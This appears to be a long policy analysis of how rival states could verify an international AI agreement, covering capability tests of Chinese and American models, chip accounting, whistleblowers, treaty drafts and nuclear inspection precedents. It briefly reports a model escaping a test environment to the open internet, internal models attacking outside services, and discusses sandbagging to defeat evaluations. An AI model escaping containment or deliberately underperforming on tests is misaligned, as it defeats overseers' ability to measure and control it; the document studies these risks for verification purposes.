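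Kimi K3's hosting setup allowed only some of the usual tests, so its overall hacking score comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wide uncertainty interval. Kimi K3 scored 32% on that benchmark and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), completed two weeks earlier, reported a score of 21% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark.

### Disagreements about the gap

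In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) object that three benchmarks produced most of V4 Pro's apparent lag. CAISI ran only part of the first, a hacking benchmark, on V4 Pro and extrapolated the rest. The second, PortBench, is private. CAISI scored the third, an abstract reasoning test, differently from the test's public leaderboard.

These three benchmarks account for half the result because CAISI gives equal weight to each of five subject areas. Hacking and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each, so each of those counts for a fifth. PortBench was one of two in software, so it counts for a tenth. On each of the other six, V4 Pro came within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5.

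Private tests are still worth including, because developers can train for public ones. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost half. On private benchmarks, it estimates that open models are 8–10 months behind. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running V4 Pro properly. But the Chinese government can't inspect PortBench, so it has little reason to accept a result that depends on that test.

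Brand and Lambert also criticize the simple tools and fixed token budgets that testers give the models. They would let each model use the coding software it works best with. They disagree about what this would show, because Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

Other critics question CAISI's motives. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford accuses the agency of turning open science into a security scare and points out that its report contains no evidence of malicious code or backdoors. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI dangerous.

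An agency whose government wants to show that American companies are ahead has less reason to try hard to get a Chinese model to perform at its best. Under a capability cap, the incentive would reverse. So even if CAISI ran every test honestly, the published lags could be too large to use in enforcing an agreement.

Estimates from other sources vary. DeepSeek's own technical paper says V4 trails the best models by about 3–6 months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, puts Chinese models 3–12 months behind. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), which introduces a Chinese translation of the think tank's report, calls the report a product of confrontational thinking and tells readers not to take it as objective fact.

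China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at a record low of around 3 percent in October. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. Both could be right, because a small difference in scores can take many months to close on a nearly saturated test.

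The range of 3 to 12 months is too wide for enforcing a cap. If the best public US model has a time horizon of 27 hours and horizons double every 3.6 months, a model 3 months behind would have a horizon of about 15 hours, and one 12 months behind would have a horizon of less than 3 hours.

### Open Chinese models and closed American ones

CAISI downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran it on cloud servers under its own control, so the company couldn't see the questions or adjust the model during the test. CAISI had to access the American models through their companies' interfaces. For the capability tests, it used versions of these models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't get.

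A Chinese institute would find it much harder to test the leading American models. It would probably have to use the public version, if it could get an account at all. The model might refuse hacking and biology tasks, and the company could read the questions and close the account. Without the weights, the institute couldn't fine-tune the model or test its lineage. Some American models are open, including one from OpenAI that CAISI tested in 2025, but the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the United States lacks an open alternative that competes with Chinese models on price and performance.

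As a result, China can learn the least about the models it has the most reason to worry about.

CAISI left the models' built-in refusals in place, though anyone with the open weights can remove them. Its scores could therefore be too low, but Chinese companies competing for users have little reason to make their models underperform.

Open weights also let people outside government look for problems. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) cites a report that Kimi K3 escaped from a third party's test environment and reached the open internet.

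The US government could still stop publishing its own results. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote in June about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop, shortly after an executive order directed security agencies to develop a classified process for testing AI models' hacking ability. CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 the following month, but Khanna writes that it has stopped releasing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Classified results can't settle a dispute with China unless the government shares them, though they can still guide American policy.

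A Chinese decision to stop releasing weights would be a bigger loss. The reasons for releasing them are partly commercial. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing power to meet demand, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own chips. A developer with plenty of chips might prefer to keep the model closed and charge everyone who uses it.

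The House committee describes open release as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and says the "monetization phase has begun". If Chinese developers closed their new models, American testers would be limited to whatever the public interfaces allowed. They could keep studying the old weights, but would soon learn little from them about what Chinese developers could do.

An agreement with a capability cap might hasten this change, because a government that knew its rival would use published weights as evidence of a violation could tell its companies to stop publishing. Negotiators could require developers to keep releasing weights, but that would also give dangerous models to everyone else. Inspections at a jointly guarded site would be a safer way to assess models near the cap.

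### What companies keep to themselves

A country's public models give only a lower bound on what its developers can do. For example, on October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

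The public learned of this ability because OpenAI chose to announce it. Foreign intelligence services may have known earlier, but tests of the company's public models would not have measured the model that did the work. A state that had broken an agreement would have strong reason to hide a scientific success that a company like OpenAI would want to publicize.

A short delay before release can hide a large difference in capability. If the best public model has a 27-hour horizon and the developer's internal model is six months ahead, the internal model's horizon would be about 86 hours at the recent rate of progress. An agreement that requires action at 31 hours would already have been triggered, but the developer would appear to comply if judged by its public model.

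Internal models can also be exposed by accident, as OpenAI's were when they attacked outside services in July 2026. An inspecting state can't rely on such accidents, so it would have to look for other signs.

### Signs of a hidden model

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for a powerful model's effects on the economy. A country that automates much of its office work would leave traces in company accounts, employment figures and public discussion. Governments could also agree to track the production of robots, which would give early warning of factory automation. These signs are most useful for widely used models. They appear late because businesses take time to adopt new technology, and a state could keep its best model out of the economy.

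Military use is harder to observe, though intelligence agencies already watch for new weapons and changes in how rival forces operate. Even if they learn that an army uses a particular company's models, they still have to find out what those models can do. A lack of military use is also weak evidence that the models have limited capabilities. According to Huxiu's summary of the American think tank's report, Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and planning, but their energy use and slow responses have prevented wide deployment.

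Scientific papers can reveal a new method or, as with DeepSeek's, a developer's own view of how far behind it is. A sudden stop in publishing may also be a clue. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. Silence is a weaker clue in AI because companies also withhold methods to protect profits.

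Job advertisements show what an organization plans to work on, such as larger data centers or biology, but not whether the work succeeds. If a laboratory hired fewer programmers while releasing more software, it might have automated some of its research, but it might equally have run short of money or moved the work to a contractor.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also considers financial records and energy use. Unusual payments for chips or a large unexplained demand for electricity could expose a hidden data center. But a state could buy the chips through shell companies or put the data center inside a power plant. Even if inspectors found the data center, they would still have to work out what its owner's models could do.

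### Information from insiders

A whistleblower can directly reveal that a secret model exists and describe what it has done. Wasil and colleagues suggest encouraging such reports with financial rewards and secure reporting channels. They cite a US program that pays people who report securities violations 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Three whistleblowers received $83 million after exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' funds.

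Someone exposing a state's AI program would need protection more than money. Scher and Thiergart propose guaranteed asylum and reporting channels that can withstand intense government surveillance. Since a government could still stop its employees from making contact, inspectors could interview them regularly at neutral locations. The interviews would require the inspected state's consent, and employees might stay silent to protect relatives at home.

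Small projects are much easier to keep secret. Suppose each employee has a 0.1% chance of reporting a violation each year, independently of the others. With *n* employees, the chance of at least one report in a year is 1 − 0.999^*n*, or about 63% with 1,000 employees and 5% with 50. If AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will need to know about the project.

Spies could provide similar information, including documents and test results. Scher and Thiergart also mention stealing a rival's model and evaluating it. This would reveal much about the model's abilities, but the rival would be unlikely to regard the theft as ordinary verification.

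Evidence from insiders is difficult to use openly. An informant may be mistaken or working for the other side, and publishing enough detail to convince other governments could expose the informant. Such evidence would be more useful for deciding where to demand an inspection. An agreement could let a state request a limited number of inspections each year without revealing why, so that it could act on a tip while protecting its source.

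### The uses that are hardest to see

Scher and Thiergart warn that outsiders may struggle to detect AI systems doing AI research or carrying out cyber operations. These are among the uses a rival would most want to know about.

An AI system doing research can stay inside the data center where it runs, and it mainly produces code, experimental results and better models. Outsiders might notice the developer's public models improving faster, but more chips or staff could also explain that. Even METR, with its extensive access to Anthropic, could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up.

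Attackers try to hide cyber operations from their victims. A victim that finds an intrusion may not be able to tell which state was responsible, or whether a model or a large team of people did the work. Many skilled attacks at once would suggest automation, but a state could avoid leaving that clue by using its model sparingly.

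## Combining capability checks with chip counts

Inspectors can test only the models they know about, and a secret laboratory would never submit its models for testing. Accounting for chips helps fill this gap. If inspectors know where all of a state's AI chips are and what work they did, the state has no unaccounted-for computing power left for a large secret model.

Chip accounting isn't sufficient on its own. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking only totals, such as the FLOP used to train a model, probably won't be enough. An agreement needs both chip accounting and capability checks, and each makes the other more useful.

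### Four claims to verify

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from a framework that nuclear inspectors use and breaks the problem into four goals. It covers only large-scale AI, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

| Goal | Checks that help | How a state could cheat if nobody checked |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations are accurate | Re-running samples, auditing training records | Declare a weak model and use a strong one |
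| Declared models have the required properties | Capability tests | Declare a dangerous model and hope nobody notices |
| Declared clusters do no hidden work | Comparing declared work with what the chips could have done | Train a secret model on known chips |
| No hidden clusters exist | Tracking chips, intelligence work, whistleblowers | Train a secret model in an unknown building |

If all four claims are true, every large use of AI compute complies with the agreement. Capability tests address only one of them.

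Checking for hidden work on declared clusters requires precise measurement. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed performs about 1.3×10^26 operations a year. If inspectors can account for that work only to within 5%, a state could hide about 6×10^24 FLOP, enough for six secret training runs of 10^24 FLOP each. To rule out even one such run, inspectors would have to account for the work to within 0.8%. Algorithmic progress makes this harder even when every chip is declared. If better methods made a run of 10^23 FLOP just as dangerous, inspectors would have to account for the work to within 0.08%.

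Baker and colleagues considered tracking electricity or algorithms instead of chips. They prefer chips because electricity has too many other uses, and because algorithms take up so little physical space that finding them would require much more intrusive inspections.

One proposal has six layers of checks: security features inside chips, taps on network cables, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Each layer could in principle cover all four goals. The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. A state could probably evade the hardware layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

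### When checks fail together

Suppose an agreement has three independent checks, and each catches half of all violations. The chance that a violation gets past all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so together they catch 87.5%.

Suppose the three checks are a capability test, a re-run of sampled work and an audit of training records. Each depends on the inspected state presenting a model or a record. If the state has a cluster that inspectors don't know about, all three checks miss every violation there. The overall detection rate would be about 44% if half of all violations took place in hidden clusters, but zero is more realistic because a state that plans to cheat can choose where to do it.

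| Checks in place | Caught on declared chips | Caught in a hidden cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Three checks on declared work | 87.5% | 0% |
| Four checks on declared work | 93.8% | 0% |
| Three checks on declared work, plus a search that finds half of hidden clusters | 87.5% | 50% |

A fourth check on declared work adds six percentage points to the chance of catching a cheat, in an area where the agreement was already strong. A mediocre search for hidden clusters helps far more. Baker and colleagues make the general point that the chance of catching a careful cheat is roughly the chance of detection at whichever goal inspectors verify worst.

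One exception is when a state splits a violation, doing half of a forbidden run on declared chips and half on hidden ones. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting the limit for each goal at half the overall limit.

Checks that look different can also share a weakness. Network taps and power sensors both produce data that someone has to analyze on trusted computers, so a state that compromised those computers might defeat both. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews both fail if the secret team is small and loyal. If a shared flaw defeats every check in 20% of cases, adding more checks with the same flaw can't raise the detection rate above 80%.

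Negotiators should pick checks that fail for different reasons. To defeat chip tracking, staff interviews and capability tests, a state would need to do all three of the following: divert chips from the supply chain, keep its staff quiet and make a model underperform. A mistake in any of these could lead inspectors to the others.

### Letting test results move the compute limit

Capability tests can also keep a compute threshold up to date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, describes how this could work. The paper uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks.

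The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on existing models. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. An international technical body would evaluate models trained in this range and could lower the limits if the results showed that methods had improved.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict before training a model what it will be able to do. Their approach is to test permitted models and use the results to decide how much compute the next ones may have.

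A simple rule for the new limit would be

new limit = old limit / (measured gain × gain expected before the next review)

Suppose a model trained with 10^23 FLOP this year matches one that took 10^24 last year, a measured gain of tenfold. If progress continues at the same rate and the next review is six months away, the expected gain by then is another factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2. The limit should therefore fall from 10^24 to about 3×10^22 FLOP. Without the allowance for future progress, the limit would be too high the day after the review.

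Scher and colleagues would let states keep clusters of up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. They estimate that such a cluster needs about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. The 16-chip limit has to fall as methods improve.

| Yearly fall in compute for fixed capability | 10^24 limit after one year | Time until it reaches 10^22 | Time until the 16-chip limit reaches one chip |
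|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3×10^23 | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 6× | 1.7×10^23 | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 10× | 1.0×10^23 | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 60× | 1.7×10^22 | 1.1 years | 8 months |

Scher and colleagues use the 3× rate, the slowest of the four. At Epoch AI's best guess of 10×, inspectors would be looking for individual chips after a little over a year. All four rates apply to a world with almost no limits on research or computing, so progress under an agreement should be slower, though nobody has measured by how much.

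The limit is probably already out of date, because Scher and colleagues based it on the methods of August 2025. If methods become 3× to 10× more efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP sixteen months later would match a run of between 4×10^24 and 2×10^25 FLOP using the older methods.

Tests of mid-sized models, like the small-model tests of secret training code, will tend to understate the gain, which would leave the limit too high.

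Politics could also keep the limit too high. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days. After that, the change would need approval from a council on which the United States and China each have a veto. If either benefited from the higher limit, it could wait out the thirty days and then veto the change. It would be safer for the limit to fall automatically unless both states agreed that the test results justified a slower schedule. If methods improve tenfold a year, the limit would need to fall by a factor of 1.8 each quarter.

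### Three complete packages

Three detailed proposals combine these checks in different ways. The first is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The second is Plan A, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China slow AI development together until about 2040. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group mentioned earlier. The third is the set of verification methods in Harack and colleagues, which states could use to enforce many different rules.

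| | Scher and colleagues | Plan A | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Training compute | A capability ceiling that both states raise together | Whatever rules the states agree on |
| Chips | Clusters above 16 H100s go to monitored sites | Nearly all chips go to jointly audited data centers | Data centers get special verification hardware |
| Answer to algorithmic progress | Ban the research that drives it | Publish research, and ban some methods case by case | Assume it will be rapid and design the checks to cope |

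Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, but would exempt research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis. An objection is that this ban would be much harder to verify than a ban on large training runs.

They reply that few people can do this research. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The United States and China could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Most researchers would obey the law. Inspectors would also check that monitored training runs used only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research.

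This is a reasonable answer for large programs, which eventually need to test their ideas on many chips, but it is much weaker for small ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that work on a different approach to AI might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. They still think the ban is necessary, because otherwise consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that governments could or should monitor them.

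**Publishing research.** Secret projects would also get the methods published under Plan A, and what they could do with them would depend largely on how many chips they could hide. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the planners' estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 1.5% for a secret project.

The planners expect such a project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because it would have so little compute. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, helps to check this. It gives a best guess that a tenfold cut in research compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, six times slower. If the same relationship holds for larger cuts, a project with 1.5% of the compute would be about 26 times slower, or 10 to 44 times slower across the planners' 80%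 range. An explosion that would otherwise take a year would then take at least a decade, though published methods would shorten that.

A small share of the world's chips can be a large number of chips. In a discussion of the same post, a reader quotes the scenario's estimate that China could divert 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips can perform 10^24 operations in under half an hour.

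The two plans disagree on this point. The AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with whether a secret project could overtake the legal ones, which depends on the secret project's share of the world's compute. Scher and colleagues are concerned with whether anyone could build a dangerous model, which they argue depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If a single dangerous model would be a catastrophe, keeping the legal projects ahead offers little protection.

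Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, objects that Plan A would create "dry tinder". Countries would keep building data centers while regulators stopped them from using the chips for the riskiest research. If the deal collapsed, countries could redirect all those chips to that research at once. The AI Futures Project accepts that a version of the plan limiting compute instead of algorithms could address this and would be easier to enforce.

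Someone also has to decide which published methods to ban. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while people use them. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree to a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that states would hesitate to sign an agreement with no better procedure. One of the planners replied that even case-by-case bargaining, with both sides able to see the research, would be a significant improvement on the present. That may be true, but a new method would already be public by the time the bargaining began.

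As a worst case, Harack and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress may be rapid and that developers will be able to spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency, so their checks have to cover small data centers as well as large ones. The second assumption may be too pessimistic for now. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralized training run has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model.

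The problem with this package is timing. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't verify rules on data-center computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Over those five years, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 4×10^21 to remain equally strict if methods became three times as efficient each year. If they became ten times as efficient each year, it would have to fall to 10^19, which 16 H100s can perform in about ten minutes. The AI Futures Project expects its monitoring technology to take only one or two years.

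Harack and colleagues' best reply is that AI will always need hardware, and that specialized chips will keep outperforming ordinary ones, whatever methods developers use. Checks attached to the chips should therefore remain useful longer than any particular compute threshold. States could also start with inspectors and a ban on the largest training runs while engineers build the rest.

### A method that needs few chips

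None of the packages fully resolves the objection that a small group might discover how to build dangerous AI with very little compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery of that size would require immediately lowering a limit of 10^24 FLOP to 1.4×10^23, and inspectors would have seen no gradual trend beforehand.

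Some evidence suggests that this is unlikely. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past gains came from changes that help more in large training runs, so a small group would benefit less. The AI Futures Project wants to encourage such methods because they would help legal projects more than secret ones. But it lists as an open question how much limiting large experiments would slow progress in methods. The gains from a completely different approach to AI might not depend on scale in this way.

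If a declared laboratory found such a method, tests of its mid-sized models would probably reveal it, and the two states could lower their limits. A secret group that found it might have no declared model to test and no cluster large enough to notice. Inspectors would then have to rely on interviews, spies and whistleblowers, which work worst against small groups.

Baker and colleagues conclude that states probably can't permanently prevent a given capability from spreading. They propose using verification to ensure that governments understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities become cheap. If governments needed more time, they could restrict chip production and perhaps the algorithms research that uses the most computing power.

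Scher and colleagues doubt that defenses will always be ready in time, or that they will exist at all against some threats, such as certain biological weapons. If they are right, the extra time gained through verification is useful only if governments also limit the research that would shorten it.

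## What rival states would accept

A state that accepts inspections can learn about its rival, but it also has to reveal information about itself. Protected hardware and jointly guarded sites limit how much it reveals, but a cautious government would also consider what it would lose if these protections failed. The table ranks the checks from least to most revealing.

| Check | What the rival learns if the safeguards hold | What the rival could get if they fail |
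|---|---|---|
| Registry entry | Which declared models exist, plus any facts the entry discloses | Compute figures and test results that show how efficient the state's methods are |
| Score from a sealed test | One number, or only pass or fail | A copy of the weights |
| Test with fine-tuning | A score, and how much extra training raises it | The weights, plus a trained version that may be stronger than the original |
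| Training record | Whether sampled segments replay correctly | The methods, the data and saved copies of the model |
| Weights, examined directly | The model's size, its ancestry and some of its internal activity | The weights, and a detailed knowledge of the model's weak points |

The largest jump in risk comes between registration and the sealed test, because the test is the first step at which the weights leave the owner's sole control. Inspecting the weights ranks as riskier than auditing the training record because inspectors need weeks of open-ended work, which gives them more chances to take something, while auditors can replay a few segments by a fixed procedure. That order is arguable, since a leaked record might do more lasting damage.

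States could accept different checks for different models. They could register every model, run sealed tests on the most capable, and fine-tune only those that score close to a limit.

### Access that reassures also exposes

States rarely agree to avoid arms races, even though arms races are expensive for both sides. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2020) attribute this to the problem of monitoring. An agreement has to make a state transparent enough to show that it is complying, but not so transparent that it becomes vulnerable. If detecting a violation takes more access than the inspected state can safely give, the states will not reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with one.

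After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had to investigate Saddam Hussein's security forces, because those forces were hiding evidence of weapons programs. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the same forces.

Monitoring data can also reveal targets, as Vaynman points out in the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*. A list of every AI data center, with addresses, would help a country plan sabotage or air strikes. Capability scores don't reveal locations, but a government that learned from them that its rival's models were poor at defending networks could strike before those models improved.

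*Dual Use Deception*, by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, examines how easily inspectors can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, and how closely the technology is tied into the armed forces and the wider economy. Inspectors need more access to detect a violation when the two versions look alike, and that access exposes more information unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

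Missile silos are easy to monitor because they are large, fixed and easy to recognize. Biotechnology is much harder. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, places AI data centers between silos and fermenters. The data centers are easy to see, but the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programs.

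Like a fermenter, an AI model can have both civilian and military uses. The same weights can write a bank's software and look for flaws in an enemy's network. A capability cap partly avoids this problem, because inspectors only have to find out what a model can do, not what it is for. But the cap also rules out civilian uses, such as finding software flaws to fix them.

The cap still leaves a state exposed. If its hospitals, ministries and army all use the same model, inspectors who learn how to trick that model have learned how to attack all of these institutions.

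### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that new technology can make agreement harder, even though it should help inspectors. Satellites and automated analysis can detect activity without anyone entering a sensitive building, but software that finds a forbidden training run can also extract military and commercial secrets from the same data. A state that fears this will hand over less data. Its rival is then less sure that the state is complying and asks for more access, which increases the state's fear. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use the remaining doubt to demand even stricter inspections.

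Stored data make this worse, because the inspected state has to consider what analysts could learn from them with future tools. Records of chip use that seem harmless today might later show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its computers are.

Daley is writing about monitoring compute, but a sealed capability test largely avoids the problem of stored data. If the states hold the test every quarter and release only pass or fail, ten years of results contain 40 bits of information, and no future software can get more out of them. Even numerical scores on a 1,000-question test would come to only about 400 bits. Power readings taken once a second for ten years would come to more than 300 million numbers.

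However, those few bits may be what the state wanted to hide. Daley's main proposal is "filterability", or separating the evidence of compliance from everything else and letting the inspected state check what inspectors kept. This could work for power readings, which reveal secrets only incidentally. It works less well for a capability score, because the capability of a state's models is itself a secret.

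Capability inspectors will also find it harder than chip inspectors to stop asking for more access. Chip inspectors who have searched 90% of the buildings on a list can finish by searching the rest. But when a model scores low on a test, capability inspectors still can't rule out sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), so they will want to fine-tune the model, then see its training record, then examine its weights. The state will be less willing to grant each request than the one before.

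The inspecting state would also risk revealing its elicitation methods. Its inspectors would have to use their best ones to get the best performance out of a rival's model, and the model's owner could copy them afterward.

Daley's argument therefore applies more strongly to open-ended capability testing than to chip counts. It applies less strongly to a sealed test with a fixed procedure, if both states agree in advance to accept the remaining doubt.

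### Why the leading state might refuse

A government that is ahead may think it has nothing to gain from revealing its lead. Daley accepts this argument if the lead could become permanent, because revealing it would give the rival time to respond. The United States has another reason to hesitate. It can already test China's open models, so China would probably learn more than the United States from reciprocal tests.

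How good this argument is depends on how likely the lead is to last. Suppose a government values mutual warning at 1 if its lead turns out to be temporary, but would lose 10 by warning its rival if the lead could have become permanent. If the chance of permanence is *p*, the government should accept monitoring when

(1 − p) × 1 > p × 10

which means when *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. A government that puts the chance at 5% should accept, and one that puts it at 20% should refuse. No inspector can tell them which figure is right.

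A change of government could change what monitoring a rival state would accept. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book, summarized in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that uncertainty from leadership transitions or social unrest can make arms control possible between rivals.

The best reply to the leading state is that leads in AI are short and hard to measure. If a rival is 3 to 12 months behind, one new training method could reverse the order, and the former leader would then want the warnings it had refused to give. A secret lead is also dangerous if the rival overestimates it and acts recklessly. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side in recent talks with China, called for more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

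A pass-or-fail test doesn't have to reveal which country leads or by how much. If one country's best model has a time horizon of 86 hours and the other's has one of 40 hours, both pass under a 100-hour cap, and neither government learns which is ahead.

Under a cap, the leading state gives up more than information, because its rival can catch up while it waits at the limit. Daley's article discusses a weaker agreement, in which each side gets warning of the other's large training runs and both can keep developing. This agreement would do less to prevent a dangerous model, but the leading state would give up less by signing it.

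### Precedents from nuclear and chemical inspections

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year and Washington asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

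No scientist had calculated that three visits were too few or that seven were enough. If seismographs had recorded 100 ambiguous tremors a year, five of them secret tests, inspectors choosing sites at random would have had a 14% chance of finding at least one test with three visits and a 31% chance with seven. Choosing the most suspicious sites would have improved those odds, but each government still had to decide how much risk to accept.

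Rival states would face the same dispute over any yearly quota of AI inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union had over nuclear test inspections. AI negotiations might also end in a similar way, with governments limiting what they can easily see, such as very large training runs, and leaving out fine-tuning and internal use. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests, and both superpowers continued them for decades.

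The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a surprise inspection of a site in another member's territory. Its executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of the council's members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected state then negotiates what the inspectors will see, a process called managed access. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether banned substances are present. It can also ask inspectors to pick rooms at random instead of entering all of them. If it refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion another way.

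Managed access rules would suit visits to data centers. Inspectors could count chips while covers hid the screens, or open a few server racks at random. The rule that a state refusing access must offer other evidence would also be useful for capability tests, where a state might not let inspectors fine-tune its model. But managed access is a poor fit for the model itself, because nobody can cover the sensitive part of a weights file and still run it.

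The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 108 hours between inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site. Chemical traces can survive that long, but a state can move or erase a model in minutes, so AI inspectors would need tamper-resistant logs that existed before they arrived.

In the convention's first 25 years, no state demanded one of these inspections. Demanding one amounts to accusing another government of cheating, so states that want regular evidence about each other's models would do better to schedule routine tests.

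**Information barriers.** Inspectors can check whether a warhead is genuine by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement could reveal how the warhead works. An information barrier is a sealed device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and shows the inspectors only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together. No treaty has yet relied on one to verify warheads.

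The inspectors have to be sure the owner hasn't rigged the device, and the owner has to be sure it won't leak information, so each side would like to be the last to examine it before the measurement.

A sealed capability test applies the same idea to a model, and its builders will face the same dispute over who controls the equipment. But a warhead inspection of this kind usually confirms that something is present, so an owner who wants to pass has to supply real plutonium. Under a capability cap, the owner has to show that the model lacks an ability, which is much easier to fake.

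### How many false alarms are acceptable?

Suppose 5% of the states that inspectors test are cheating. The test catches 80% of the cheats but raises a false alarm for 10% of honest states. In 1,000 tests, the 50 on cheating states produce 40 correct alarms and the 950 on honest states produce 95 false ones, so only about 30% of alarms are correct.

The states could make the test more or less sensitive by changing the score that sets off an alarm. The other two rows use invented figures to show their options.

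| Setting | Cheats caught | Honest states accused | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95% | 30% | 14% |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Cautious | 50% | 1% | 72% |

Whether a setting is adequate depends on how bad a government thinks each kind of error is, which statistics can't show. At the middle setting, there are 95 false alarms for every 40 real ones, so punishing a state after every alarm is worthwhile only if ignoring a real violation is at least 2.4 times as bad as punishing an honest state. A government that fears losing control of AI might say it is a thousand times as bad, while one that fears losing its most valuable industry to a mistaken accusation might put the ratio below one.

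Two governments may also interpret the same alarm differently. One that believes 30% of tested states cheat, rather than 5%, will conclude that 77% of alarms at the middle setting are real.

More frequent testing produces more false alarms. An honest state that is tested every quarter has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm a year, if the results are independent. A failed test should therefore lead to a retest before any penalty. If the second test is independent and has the same error rates, 77% of states that fail both will be cheating, but requiring two failures will catch only 64% of cheating states. In practice, the errors would often repeat, because a model that sandbags on one test will probably sandbag on the next.

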